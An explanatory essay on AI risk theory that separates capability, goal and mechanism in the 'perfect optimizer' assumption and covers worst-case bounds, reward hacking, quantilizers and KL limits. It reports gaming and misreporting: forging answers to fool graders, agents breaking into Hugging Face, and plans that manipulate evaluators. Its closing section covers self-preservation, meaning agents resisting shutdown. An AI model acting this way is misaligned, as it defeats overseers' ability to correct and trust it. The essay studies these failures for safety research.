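# What "assume a perfect optimizer" assumes: capability, goals and internal mechanism as separate worst cases

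## Three assumptions inside one, and when a worst case is a bound

In research on AI risk, a perfect optimizer is an idealized agent with one fixed goal and unlimited competence. It always picks the available option that ranks highest by that goal. No real AI system is like this, but theorists use the idea partly because it keeps the mathematics simple and partly because it seems cautious. They reason that if a perfect optimizer would do no harm in some setting, a less competent system would do none either. An assumption is conservative if it can make estimated harm too high but never too low, and people often describe the perfect optimizer as a conservative assumption.

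Arguments about AI risk usually assume a perfect optimizer with a bad goal. This combines three assumptions: that the system is as competent as possible, that its goal is as bad as possible, and that it works by picking the highest-scoring option. These need not all be true of the same system. A brilliant system can have a harmless goal, a system with a terrible goal can be too weak to achieve it, and a system that runs on habit may never compare options. Only some combinations of the three assumptions make an estimate of harm conservative, while the rest just change the prediction of what a system will do.

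### The basic terms

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions. In a trained model, the policy is the network's behaviour. A system's capability is the set of policies it can carry out, so a more capable system has a larger set. Its goal, if it has one, is the ranking of outcomes that its choices serve. Its mechanism is the internal process that produces those choices, such as a search through possible plans, a stock of learned habits, or some mixture. Argmax is the mechanism that always picks the option with the highest score.

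Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try things out and using a number, the reward, to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that led to it. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, uses "reward" for any signal that guides learning in this way. The grader is the process that produces the reward. Since nobody can write down exactly what people want, developers reward a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it.

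OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) contains a good example of a proxy. To get good summaries, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on outside labelers' choices between pairs of summaries. The labelers wanted to work fast, and summaries that copy whole sentences from the article are quick to check, so the model learned to copy. On one collection of news articles, only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in the reference summaries. The labelers preferred the copied summaries to the reference summaries, but the researchers disagreed.

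A reward, which developers apply during training, is different from a goal, which the finished model may or may not have. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the common belief that training produces models that satisfy the objective their developers specified, and argues that this belief fails in every realistic setting. Training uses limited data and a network that can only approximate the ideal solution, and it stops before finding the best network available. Anyone who assumes a perfect optimizer of the reward assumes that none of these three limits causes error.

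### Varying one assumption at a time

A program whose goal is to empty an inbox as fast as possible will sort messages into folders if that is all it can do. If it is also allowed to delete messages, it will delete all of them, because that is faster. This changes the program's capability but not its goal or mechanism. If the permissions stay the same but the goal becomes sending as many replies as possible, the program will answer every message, including the ones nobody should answer. With the original goal and permission to delete, but a mechanism learned by imitating a careful secretary, the program will read, answer and file messages. Deleting everything would be faster, but the program never compares the two approaches, so it doesn't do that.

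The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known exercise of this kind, *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, pushes capability to its limit. He imagines that an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome directly, while its code stays the same. If that code would then lead to disaster, he counts it as a bug, however weak the actual system may be, because only ignorance and weakness had prevented the disaster. He compares it to rocket code that would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix that code even if no such alignment was due for a century.

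The same OpenAI work on GPT-2 reports a real case of a goal going wrong. A bug introduced by a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training strengthened whatever the labelers liked least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the model's original way of writing, and the text stayed fluent. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI described the result as "maximally bad output". This is about as close as a real system has come to having its goal reversed while remaining competent. If the model had also lost its ability to write fluent English, the reversed goal would have been little more than a nuisance.

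Mechanism is the hardest of the three to vary alone in a trained model, because it comes out of training along with everything else. Researchers can, however, measure how far a model falls short of argmax. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal. It measures this by testing a model on subtasks to see what it can do, then giving it a larger task that requires those abilities in combination. A perfect optimizer would make full use of its abilities on the larger task, but most of the models did not, especially when the task required gathering information. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may have narrowed since, but its existence shows that capability and mechanism are different quantities and that one can measure a model's capability without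 learning its mechanism.

### Bounds and predictions

A worst-case bound is a level of harm that no system in a stated class can exceed. It is wrong only if some member of the class exceeds it, so it can be far higher than the harm most members would do and still be correct. A prediction of what a particular system will do, by contrast, can be wrong by overestimating or underestimating the harm.

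One can also plan around a bound without expecting anything like it to happen. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that expecting things to go badly is separate from choosing to work on the cases where they do. The bound can be much worse than the likely outcome. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI models, grants that the capability to do harm creates a risk, but one "of a different order" from that of a model with the propensity to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. A bound computed from capability alone would be the same for both models if they were equally capable.

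So when does the assumption of a perfect optimizer yield a bound? Let *P(c)* be the set of policies open to a system of capability *c*, and let *H(π)* be the harm that policy *π* does, averaged over chance events where there are any. Suppose that the goal is harm itself and the mechanism is argmax. The system then runs the most harmful policy it has, and the harm it does is

*M(c)* = the maximum of *H(π)* over all *π* in *P(c)*.

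Any other system that can run only policies in *P(c)* does at most *M(c)* harm, because *M(c)* is the maximum over those policies. This holds whatever the system's goal is and however it chooses a policy, even if it has no goal. If a stronger system can run every policy in *P(c)* and some others, the old worst policy is still available, so the maximum stays the same or rises. Overestimating capability therefore cannot lower the estimate of harm, which is what a conservative assumption should ensure.

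If an argmax system has a fixed goal other than harm, such as the highest score on a test, it runs the policy in *P(c)* that scores best, and the estimated harm is whatever that policy causes. Another policy in the set may well cause more harm, so a different system with the same capability could exceed the estimate. We also can no longer infer how the estimate changes as capability grows, because a larger set may contain a new top scorer that is more or less harmful than the old one. The exception is a goal that ranks some maximally harmful policy at the top of every relevant set, but such a goal gives the same estimate as maximizing harm.

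The bound depends on argmax as much as on the hostile goal. An agent that aims at harm but chooses badly may do very little, so the harm it does would be a poor upper bound on the harm other agents could do.

### Four actions

Suppose that a model sits a test with an automatic grader and has four things it could do. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Score | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work honestly | 6 | 0 |
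| Forge an answer that fools the grader | 10 | 1 |
| Break into another computer to study the grader | 4 | 50 |
| Sabotage the test system | 0 | 100 |

A perfect score maximizer forges the answer and causes a harm of 1. An adversary, meaning a system with harm as its goal and argmax as its mechanism, chooses sabotage and causes a harm of 100. A score maximizer that falsely believes the break-in scores highest breaks in, gets a score of 4, and causes a harm of 50. A system with no goal that picks one of the four actions uniformly at random causes an average harm of (0 + 1 + 50 + 100) / 4 = 37.75.

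The perfect score maximizer is the least harmful of the four. Someone who assumed perfect optimization of the score as a precaution would have estimated the harm at 1, which is too low by a factor of almost 38 for a system that picks blindly. Other numbers could change this ordering. If sabotage scored 12, the perfect score maximizer would choose it and do exactly as much harm as the adversary. But a single example is enough to refute the general claim that a perfect optimizer is always the worst case.

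Suppose the model can no longer take the last two actions, say because we have disconnected it from every other machine and locked down the test system.

| Chooser | Harm with four actions | Harm with the first two only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score maximizer | 1 | 1 |
| Adversary | 100 | 1 |
| Score maximizer who overrates the break-in | 50 | 1 |
| Uniformly random chooser | 37.75 | 0.5 |

(The third row assumes that this chooser is right about its two remaining actions.) Cutting the connection lowers the adversary's harm from 100 to 1, though the adversary is as hostile and cunning as before. Because the adversary's harm is the upper bound, every other chooser's harm is now at most 1 too. The cut makes no difference to the perfect score maximizer, so a safety engineer who modelled only that system would have seen no reason to make it.

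The same table of actions also shows how harm changes as capability grows. A very limited system might start out able only to commit sabotage, then gain the abilities to break in, do honest work and forge, in that order. A perfect score maximizer takes the best-scoring action available at each stage, so its harm goes from 100 to 50 to 0 to 1. The adversary's harm stays at 100 throughout. The order is artificial, but the last two steps are plausible. A system that learns to do a job properly has less use for drastic measures, and if it then learns to cheat, it may stop doing the job properly.

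### What belongs in *P(c)*

Developers already make safety arguments along the lines of the second table. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and one standard version is the inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an example in which the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to", which assumes a hostile goal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) states the argument more broadly, as an inability to cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses the system. Neither version includes a claim about the system's actual goal.

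The derivation of *M(c)* is valid for the true set of policies *P(c)*, but evaluators only ever have an estimate of that set. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes what a sound estimate requires. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the strategies by which the system or its users could cause an unacceptable outcome. It then designs easier stand-in tasks, such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies either. The developers train the system further on those tasks, which is called fine-tuning, and check that it still fails. For the conclusion to follow, fine-tuning has to bring out whatever ability is there, the system has to stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment, and the red team has to be about as good at finding strategies as the system and its users are. If any of these conditions fails, the real *P(c)* is larger than the tested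 one and the bound may be too low. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

A subtler way to draw the set too small is to include only what a system can do reliably. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the thing if it "tried". This definition deliberately excludes lucky successes. If a user instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. The definition is sensible for measuring skill but too narrow for bounding harm, because a system can cause damage that it could never cause reliably or deliberately. A model that would fail every test of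 skilled intrusion might still wipe a disk through a badly formed command. *P(c)* therefore has to describe everything a system could do, including blunders that a list of attack strategies would miss.

The set *P(c)* should not be so wide that it includes every output with a non-zero probability. Harding and Sharadin describe an extreme case, a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and outputs random text. It could produce any text by chance, including a working computer virus, so a set that wide would make UNIFORM count as a world-class threat and the bound would be useless. Averaging over chance avoids this. UNIFORM has no policy of writing a virus on purpose, only one of outputting random text, and the expected harm of that policy is close to zero. However, *M(c)* then limits only average harm, and a single unlucky run can exceed it. Where one occurrence would be intolerable,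 an evaluator has to assess the worst single outcome and its probability separately. Harding and Sharadin similarly say that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern.

The set depends on the model's surroundings as well as on the model itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment. It notes that a model that only produces text has fewer direct means of action than one with tools and access to infrastructure, though its influence can still be large if people or software act on what it writes. So the *c* in *P(c)* has to stand for the model together with its tools, permissions and network access. Removing network access can therefore lower a bound even if the model stays the same.

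### Where the three assumptions run together

Capability, goal and mechanism are harder to separate in a trained network than in theory, because a system of learned habits may have no single goal for an analyst to vary. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) observes that the usual misalignment scenario needs a system that has the wrong objective and pursues it coherently over a long time. The paper measures coherence by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way every time, and variance, or scatter. Across multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, the share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Within one model family, Qwen3, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent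 on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues read this as a reason to expect failures that look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That inference seems only partly justified, because a student who steadily wants to pass an exam will also give scattered answers to questions that are too hard, so scattered answers do not rule out a goal. The measurements do undermine the assumption that every failure is planned. Accidents of this kind still lie inside *P(c)*, so *M(c)* covers them on average, whereas a forecast that assumes a perfect optimizer of some goal would leave them out.

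Even when a system has a goal, its behaviour may not reveal what that goal is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model an agent as a reward function (the goal) and a planner (the mechanism) that turns the reward function into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward function is.

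A system that forges its answer in the test above could be an argmax planner with a reward for forging, a planner that always picks the worst option with the opposite reward, or a system that forges out of habit with a reward function that is zero everywhere. All three explanations fit everything the system does in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is right either, since Armstrong and Mindermann argue that degenerate planner-reward pairs like these are among the simplest. They were writing about inferring human preferences, but the one-line proof holds for any policy.

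Some outside assumption has to break the tie, and evidence from inside the network might help to supply one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that no established method reliably attributes goals to such systems. It studies a language model that has to find its way across a grid, comparing the model's moves with the best possible ones and decoding its internal states. Those states contained a coarse map that roughly tracked the model's own position and the target, and the moves were broadly consistent with the map. This is encouraging, but a toy world with one obvious goal is far simpler than an open-ended task. The difficulty of attributing goals doesn't affect *M(c)*, because its derivation never splits a policy into goal and mechanism, but it does affect predictions.

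False beliefs are the other awkward case. The score maximizer who overrates the break-in could count as incompetent, since it does not know what its actions will bring. Or the error could belong to its mechanism: the system picks the option with the highest *expected* score, and the faulty expectation is one of the parts. Nothing in the arithmetic settles this, so it takes a convention, and the convention from here on is that false beliefs are a lack of competence. Competence then has two components, the policies within a system's reach, which are *P(c)*, and the accuracy of its beliefs about what each would lead to. Correcting a belief about the grader improves the second and leaves *P(c)* alone. (Learning a password is different, because it adds new policies to the set.)

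Under this convention, more competence can mean less harm. If the mistaken score maximizer learns the true scores, it forges instead of breaking in, and its harm falls from 50 to 1. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test would also miss the break-in, because an agent that knew every fact and had these four actions to choose from would never make the mistake. Yudkowsky does keep a second line of defence for such cases, with precautions suited to the agent's realistic powers in case the design fails. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with mistaken beliefs about their scorer did break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

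## Optimizing a flawed score: how much of the harm comes from argmax

Even a system with no mistaken beliefs can do harm if its score leaves out something people care about. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when optimizing an incomplete score leads to ruin. The theorem assumes that the system optimizes the score fully. Other researchers have kept the flawed score but removed the argmax, which makes it possible to see how much of the harm came from each.

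### The incomplete proxy

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, each measuring something people value. People's utility, meaning how good they find the state overall, rises whenever any attribute rises. A shared resource constraint rules out some states, so beyond a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A robot receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. It changes the world step by step, and the model requires it to bring the proxy eventually to its highest feasible level, or to raise it forever if there is no highest level.

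The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point.

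| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy works well at first, up to the middle row, which is the best state the constraint allows. After that, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in revenue and engagement, and the system ends up worse than where it started.

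The loss here is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the state of the world settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still raise the proxy by trading a little of a missing attribute for a little more of something the proxy counts. The harm depends on how low the minimum is. Their main theorem states that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, under two conditions. The first is that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact.) Diminishing returns to each attribute, with some technical assumptions, are enough to ensure this. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

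These conditions do not all belong to the same assumption about the system.

| Condition | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The proxy leaves out something people value | A flawed goal, though not a hostile one |
| Nobody ever corrects the proxy | A fixed goal |
| An omitted attribute can fall very far | Capability: the system can reach terrible states |
| The proxy reaches its highest feasible level | Capability and mechanism together |
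| Shared constraint and diminishing returns | Nothing about the system, only about the world and people's preferences |

Much of the pessimism comes from the fourth row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the theorem holds whatever algorithm the robot uses, but this is true only of algorithms that optimize the proxy as far as possible. A recommender with the same proxy and the same powers that stopped when the proxy reached 10 would have left its users in the best possible state. But its designers can't measure well-being, so they wouldn't know to stop it at 10.

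If a system optimizes its goal fully, even a small flaw in that goal can be enough to make it fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward *M* for reaching its real goal, then must wait a very long time in an ordinary state before it can receive any more. To reach the goal, it passes through an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards it. Suppose the proxy reward is correct everywhere except that it gives the agent *M*/20 for each step spent in the intermediate state. An agent that maximizes its average proxy reward will stay there forever. If a round trip to the real goal took 100 steps, it would yield only about *M*/100 per step.

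But a wasteful robot is worse than a good optimizer in the version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model where a person checks on the robot at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the robot off. If the person knows only that the robot will raise the proxy, the robot might destroy any amount of diversity for a little ad revenue. The safest response is to switch it off immediately, for a total gain of zero. The person can do better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never sacrifices an attribute the proxy omits without putting the freed resources into the proxy. The person can then keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. As long as the robot moves slowly enough between checks, utility is sure to rise until the most important attributes matter equally.

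A second remedy forbids the robot to change the omitted attributes at all, so every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This works by shrinking the set of policies *P(c)*, without changing the goal or the mechanism. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to keep a system from changing a large and unknown list of things.

### Proxies that are safe against every policy

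*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when designers can choose an incomplete proxy that never misleads. It calls a proxy hackable if one policy can have a higher expected proxy score than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward.

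They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans each room. But if the robot may act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on average under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning just the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks it lower even though its true reward is higher.

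Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies and so useless as a guide. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and these frequencies can vary smoothly. If neither reward is constant and their rankings differ at all, they therefore rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. The result still holds for only those policies whose proxy score is within some fixed margin of the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

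This theorem doesn't assume argmax. The result is pessimistic because it covers every possible policy, which is an assumption about capability, and because its definition of hackability is strict. Misranking two policies of almost equal value counts as much as ranking a catastrophe above a paradise. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. For example, the proxy for a dishwashing robot is hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, but nobody expects training to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues do cite a 2022 experiment in which Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five.

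Later work measures the harm against a base policy, such as typical human driving. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. A base policy can also limit how hard a system optimizes.

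### Replacing argmax with a quantilizer

Suppose people trust a certain distribution over actions, called the base distribution, such as the actions a competent employee might take, each with its probability. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks at random from those. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it as something between a human and a maximizer. With *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards 0, it approaches argmax over the actions with nonzero probability in the base distribution.

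The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let *γ(a)* be the probability of action *a* under the base. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q*, so it has to divide their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1, and it gives every other action a probability of 0. Its probability *P(a)* of taking any action therefore satisfies

*P(a)* ≤ *γ(a)* / *q*.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Now let *c(a)* be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all the actions gives

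Σ *P(a)c(a)* ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *γ(a)c(a)*,

so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the base's. If the base has an expected cost of 0.001, the quantilizer's is at most 0.1 when *q* = 0.01, and at most 1 when *q* = 0.001.

An invented example shows that these limits can be reached. Suppose the base consists of 10,000 equally likely actions, one of which is a disaster that causes 10 units of harm while the rest cause none, and the score is so flawed that the disaster gets the highest score.

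| Mechanism | Actions it chooses among | Chance of disaster | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the base (*q* = 1) | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Argmax | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The goal and the available actions are the same in all four rows, so changing the mechanism alone multiplies the harm by 10,000. But if the disaster had the second-highest score, argmax would never choose it, while the quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 would still choose it one time in ten. Argmax can therefore be the less harmful mechanism, as in the four-action example, but it lacks the quantilizer's guarantee because 1/*q* grows without limit as *q* approaches 0.

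The quantilizer's guarantee is a worst case over goals with the mechanism held fixed. It holds however bad the score is, and the designers don't need to know the hidden cost. The bound *M(c)* instead limits only capability. If no available action has a cost above *M*, the two limits together keep a quantilizer's expected cost to at most *M* or the base cost divided by *q*, whichever is smaller. In the table *M* is 10, and the second limit also reaches 10 once *q* falls to 0.0001, so from that point using a quantilizer guarantees nothing extra.

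MIRI also reports that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of cost guarantee. If a cost falls on a single action, a strategy that makes that action more than 1/*q* times as likely breaks the guarantee. Any action could be the costly one, so the 1/*q* limit applies to every action. A strategy then scores best by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

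### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on how safe the base is. If the base causes a catastrophe 5% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could cause one every time, since 0.05 × 100 is more than 1. One natural base is a generative model, such as a language model, trained to imitate what people do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that adding a quantilizer to such a model probably gains little, because the quantilizer is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since the simplest way to find an action in the top 1% is to sample from the base until one turns up, which takes 100 attempts on average.

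The inequality also depends on costs never being negative. Everyday actions may have large consequences that nobody foresees, some good and some bad. These might roughly cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantilizer could keep the bad ones without the good ones that offset them. Counting only the bad consequences restores the inequality, but then the base cost is no longer small. According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

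Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. If each choice does separate harm, the harms add up, and 100 choices with a limit of 0.1 each can do 10 units of harm in total. The problem is worse when the harm depends on a combination of choices. For example, a system might enter a ten-digit code, one digit at a time, into a lock that should stay shut. The base picks digits uniformly at random, so it has a one in ten billion chance of opening the lock. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps only the best-scoring digit at each step, and if the score happens to favour the correct digits, it opens the lock every time. Making each correct digit ten times as likely, which is the most this *q* allows, makes the whole code 10^10 times as likely. A quantilizer that chose among whole codes with the same *q* would have at most a one in a billion chance of opening the lock. So the guarantee holds for a complete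 plan only if the system quantilizes complete plans, which requires a trusted base distribution over complete plans, and that is harder to get.

### Staying close to the base on average

Developers of language models already use a base policy to restrain optimization, as OpenAI did with the drift penalty in its GPT-2 work. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the score comes from a reward model trained to predict people's ratings. Developers usually measure the drift by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new distribution *P* and a base *Q* is

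*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P(x)* log(*P(x)* / *Q(x)*).

For each output *x*, the fraction is how many times likelier the new policy makes it, and KL divergence is the average of the fraction's logarithm over the new policy's outputs. A quantilizer keeps the fraction at or below 1/*q* for every output, so its KL divergence is at most log(1/*q*). A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee a low fraction for every output, because the average can stay low even when a rare output becomes enormously more likely.

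*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true utility plus an error, and shows that whether this gap matters depends on how often the error is extreme. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose that under the base model the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*², so it exceeds a million once in a trillion outputs. A new policy that produces such outputs once in 10,000 raises the average score by 100 or more, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.002. If the probability were *e*^(−*t*), a light tail, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 100.

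With heavy tails, the trick takes less KL divergence the further out one goes. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has a proxy score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. If true utility is light-tailed, that policy is hardly better for people than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this result people merely gain almost nothing, but the same theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If the harm from the base model's outputs is heavy-tailed, a policy can stay arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence and do arbitrarily large harm on average. In that case a KL limit gives no worst-case bound over goals, whereas a quantilizer does. The policy in the example multiplied the probability of errors above a million by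 100 million, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can't multiply the probability of any output by more than 100.

Light tails can reverse the conclusion. If the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit, so stronger optimization of the flawed score is better. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Kwa and colleagues find a similar difference between light and heavy tails when a system samples from the base and keeps only outputs above a threshold score. Raising the threshold is the same as lowering a quantilizer's *q*. With heavy-tailed errors, raising it eventually returns true utility to the base's average, so a quantilizer with a very small *q* would keep its cost guarantee but be of little use.

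Independence is a strong assumption, though. An error that is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality can still spoil the result if it varies more for mediocre outputs than for excellent ones. Selecting for high scores then mostly finds mediocre outputs whose scores were raised by chance.

To see which case applied in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (the units of text that language models process), and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model as well. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for strings that fooled the larger model also found little to exploit. A policy that used the best string found 1% of the time would gain less than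 0.03 in reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the measurements are weak evidence about the reward models that developers use in 2026.

In an earlier experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that true performance falls when a language model optimizes a small reward model too hard. Light tails and independence together would have prevented this. Kwa and colleagues think independence failed, perhaps because outputs with large errors also have features that people dislike. Their own theorem proves that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but they expect ordinary training with a KL penalty to reach other policies more often than not.

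### Argmax as an adversary

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to argmax on broader grounds. In many proposals for safe AI, one part of the system suggests plans, an evaluator grades them, and the system carries out the plan with the highest grade. The evaluator might be a learned model of what a wise person would approve of, and it will misjudge some plans. A system that considers only a few ordinary plans may never encounter those mistakes. But argmax considers every possible plan, so one that the evaluator badly overrates can beat every plan that is actually good. The winner might be a plan whose description manipulates the simulated person into approving it. The search then exploits the evaluator's mistakes as an attacker would, even though nobody gave the system a hostile goal.

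Turner doubts that anyone will build an evaluator that can withstand this, and concludes that designers should stop building systems that need one. He thinks the problem comes from the design and isn't a difficulty with alignment in general. A person who wants a million dollars could probably find a way to trick himself into believing he had it, but he doesn't try because he expects that to leave him no richer. He uses his judgement to choose plans without searching for whatever would make it give the highest rating.

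*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats the danger as a matter of degree. It considers helper models that train or check a main system, and argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly supplies the signal the main system is optimized for. The risk is lower when the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that inspects the main system's internal workings. The likelihood also depends on the main system's abilities, including the computing power available for finding an exploit. The harm from a flawed evaluator therefore depends partly on capability, and may go from none to a great deal as the search gets stronger.

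The usual reply to Turner is that developers may not be free to give up strong search, because a company whose AI looks for the best plans should beat an equally resourced company whose AI settles for good ones. Turner thinks the argmax agent would do worse, because it wastes effort protecting its evaluator from the very plans it is working to find. That seems right for an agent that searches every conceivable plan. It is a weaker answer to a company that doubles the search its product does and sees better results for the next few years, so competition can push systems toward argmax even if they never reach it.

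Training adds a pressure of its own, since it is also a search, through policies instead of plans, and it tends to move towards whatever the grader scores highly. A network that never compares two plans can still end up with habits that exploit the grader, because training strengthened them when they happened to work. Taking argmax out of the finished system does nothing about this. (Whether the finished system then pursues reward for its own sake is a separate matter.)

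Giving up argmax also doesn't fix a bad goal. An agent that would stop after making a few trillion paperclips is not a maximizer, but people who learned of its plan might switch it off, and preventing them could be the surest way to get the paperclips made.

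## Power-seeking theorems: a conclusion that does not need argmax

An agent that wants paperclips, or almost anything else, has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can do very little once it is switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that the same means, such as staying on and keeping options open, serve many different goals. Before Turner came to reject argmax, he, Smith and colleagues proved a formal version of this idea for perfect optimizers in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). A sequel reached much the same conclusion without assuming a perfect optimizer, so the pessimism in these theorems doesn't come from argmax.

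### What "power" and "most" mean

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern finite Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. It picks an action, which leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward count γ times as much for each step it is delayed. An optimal policy maximizes the discounted total.

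Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let *V(s, R)* be the highest discounted total that the agent can collect from state *s* under reward function *R*. Then

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over *R* of [*V(s, R)* − *R(s)*].

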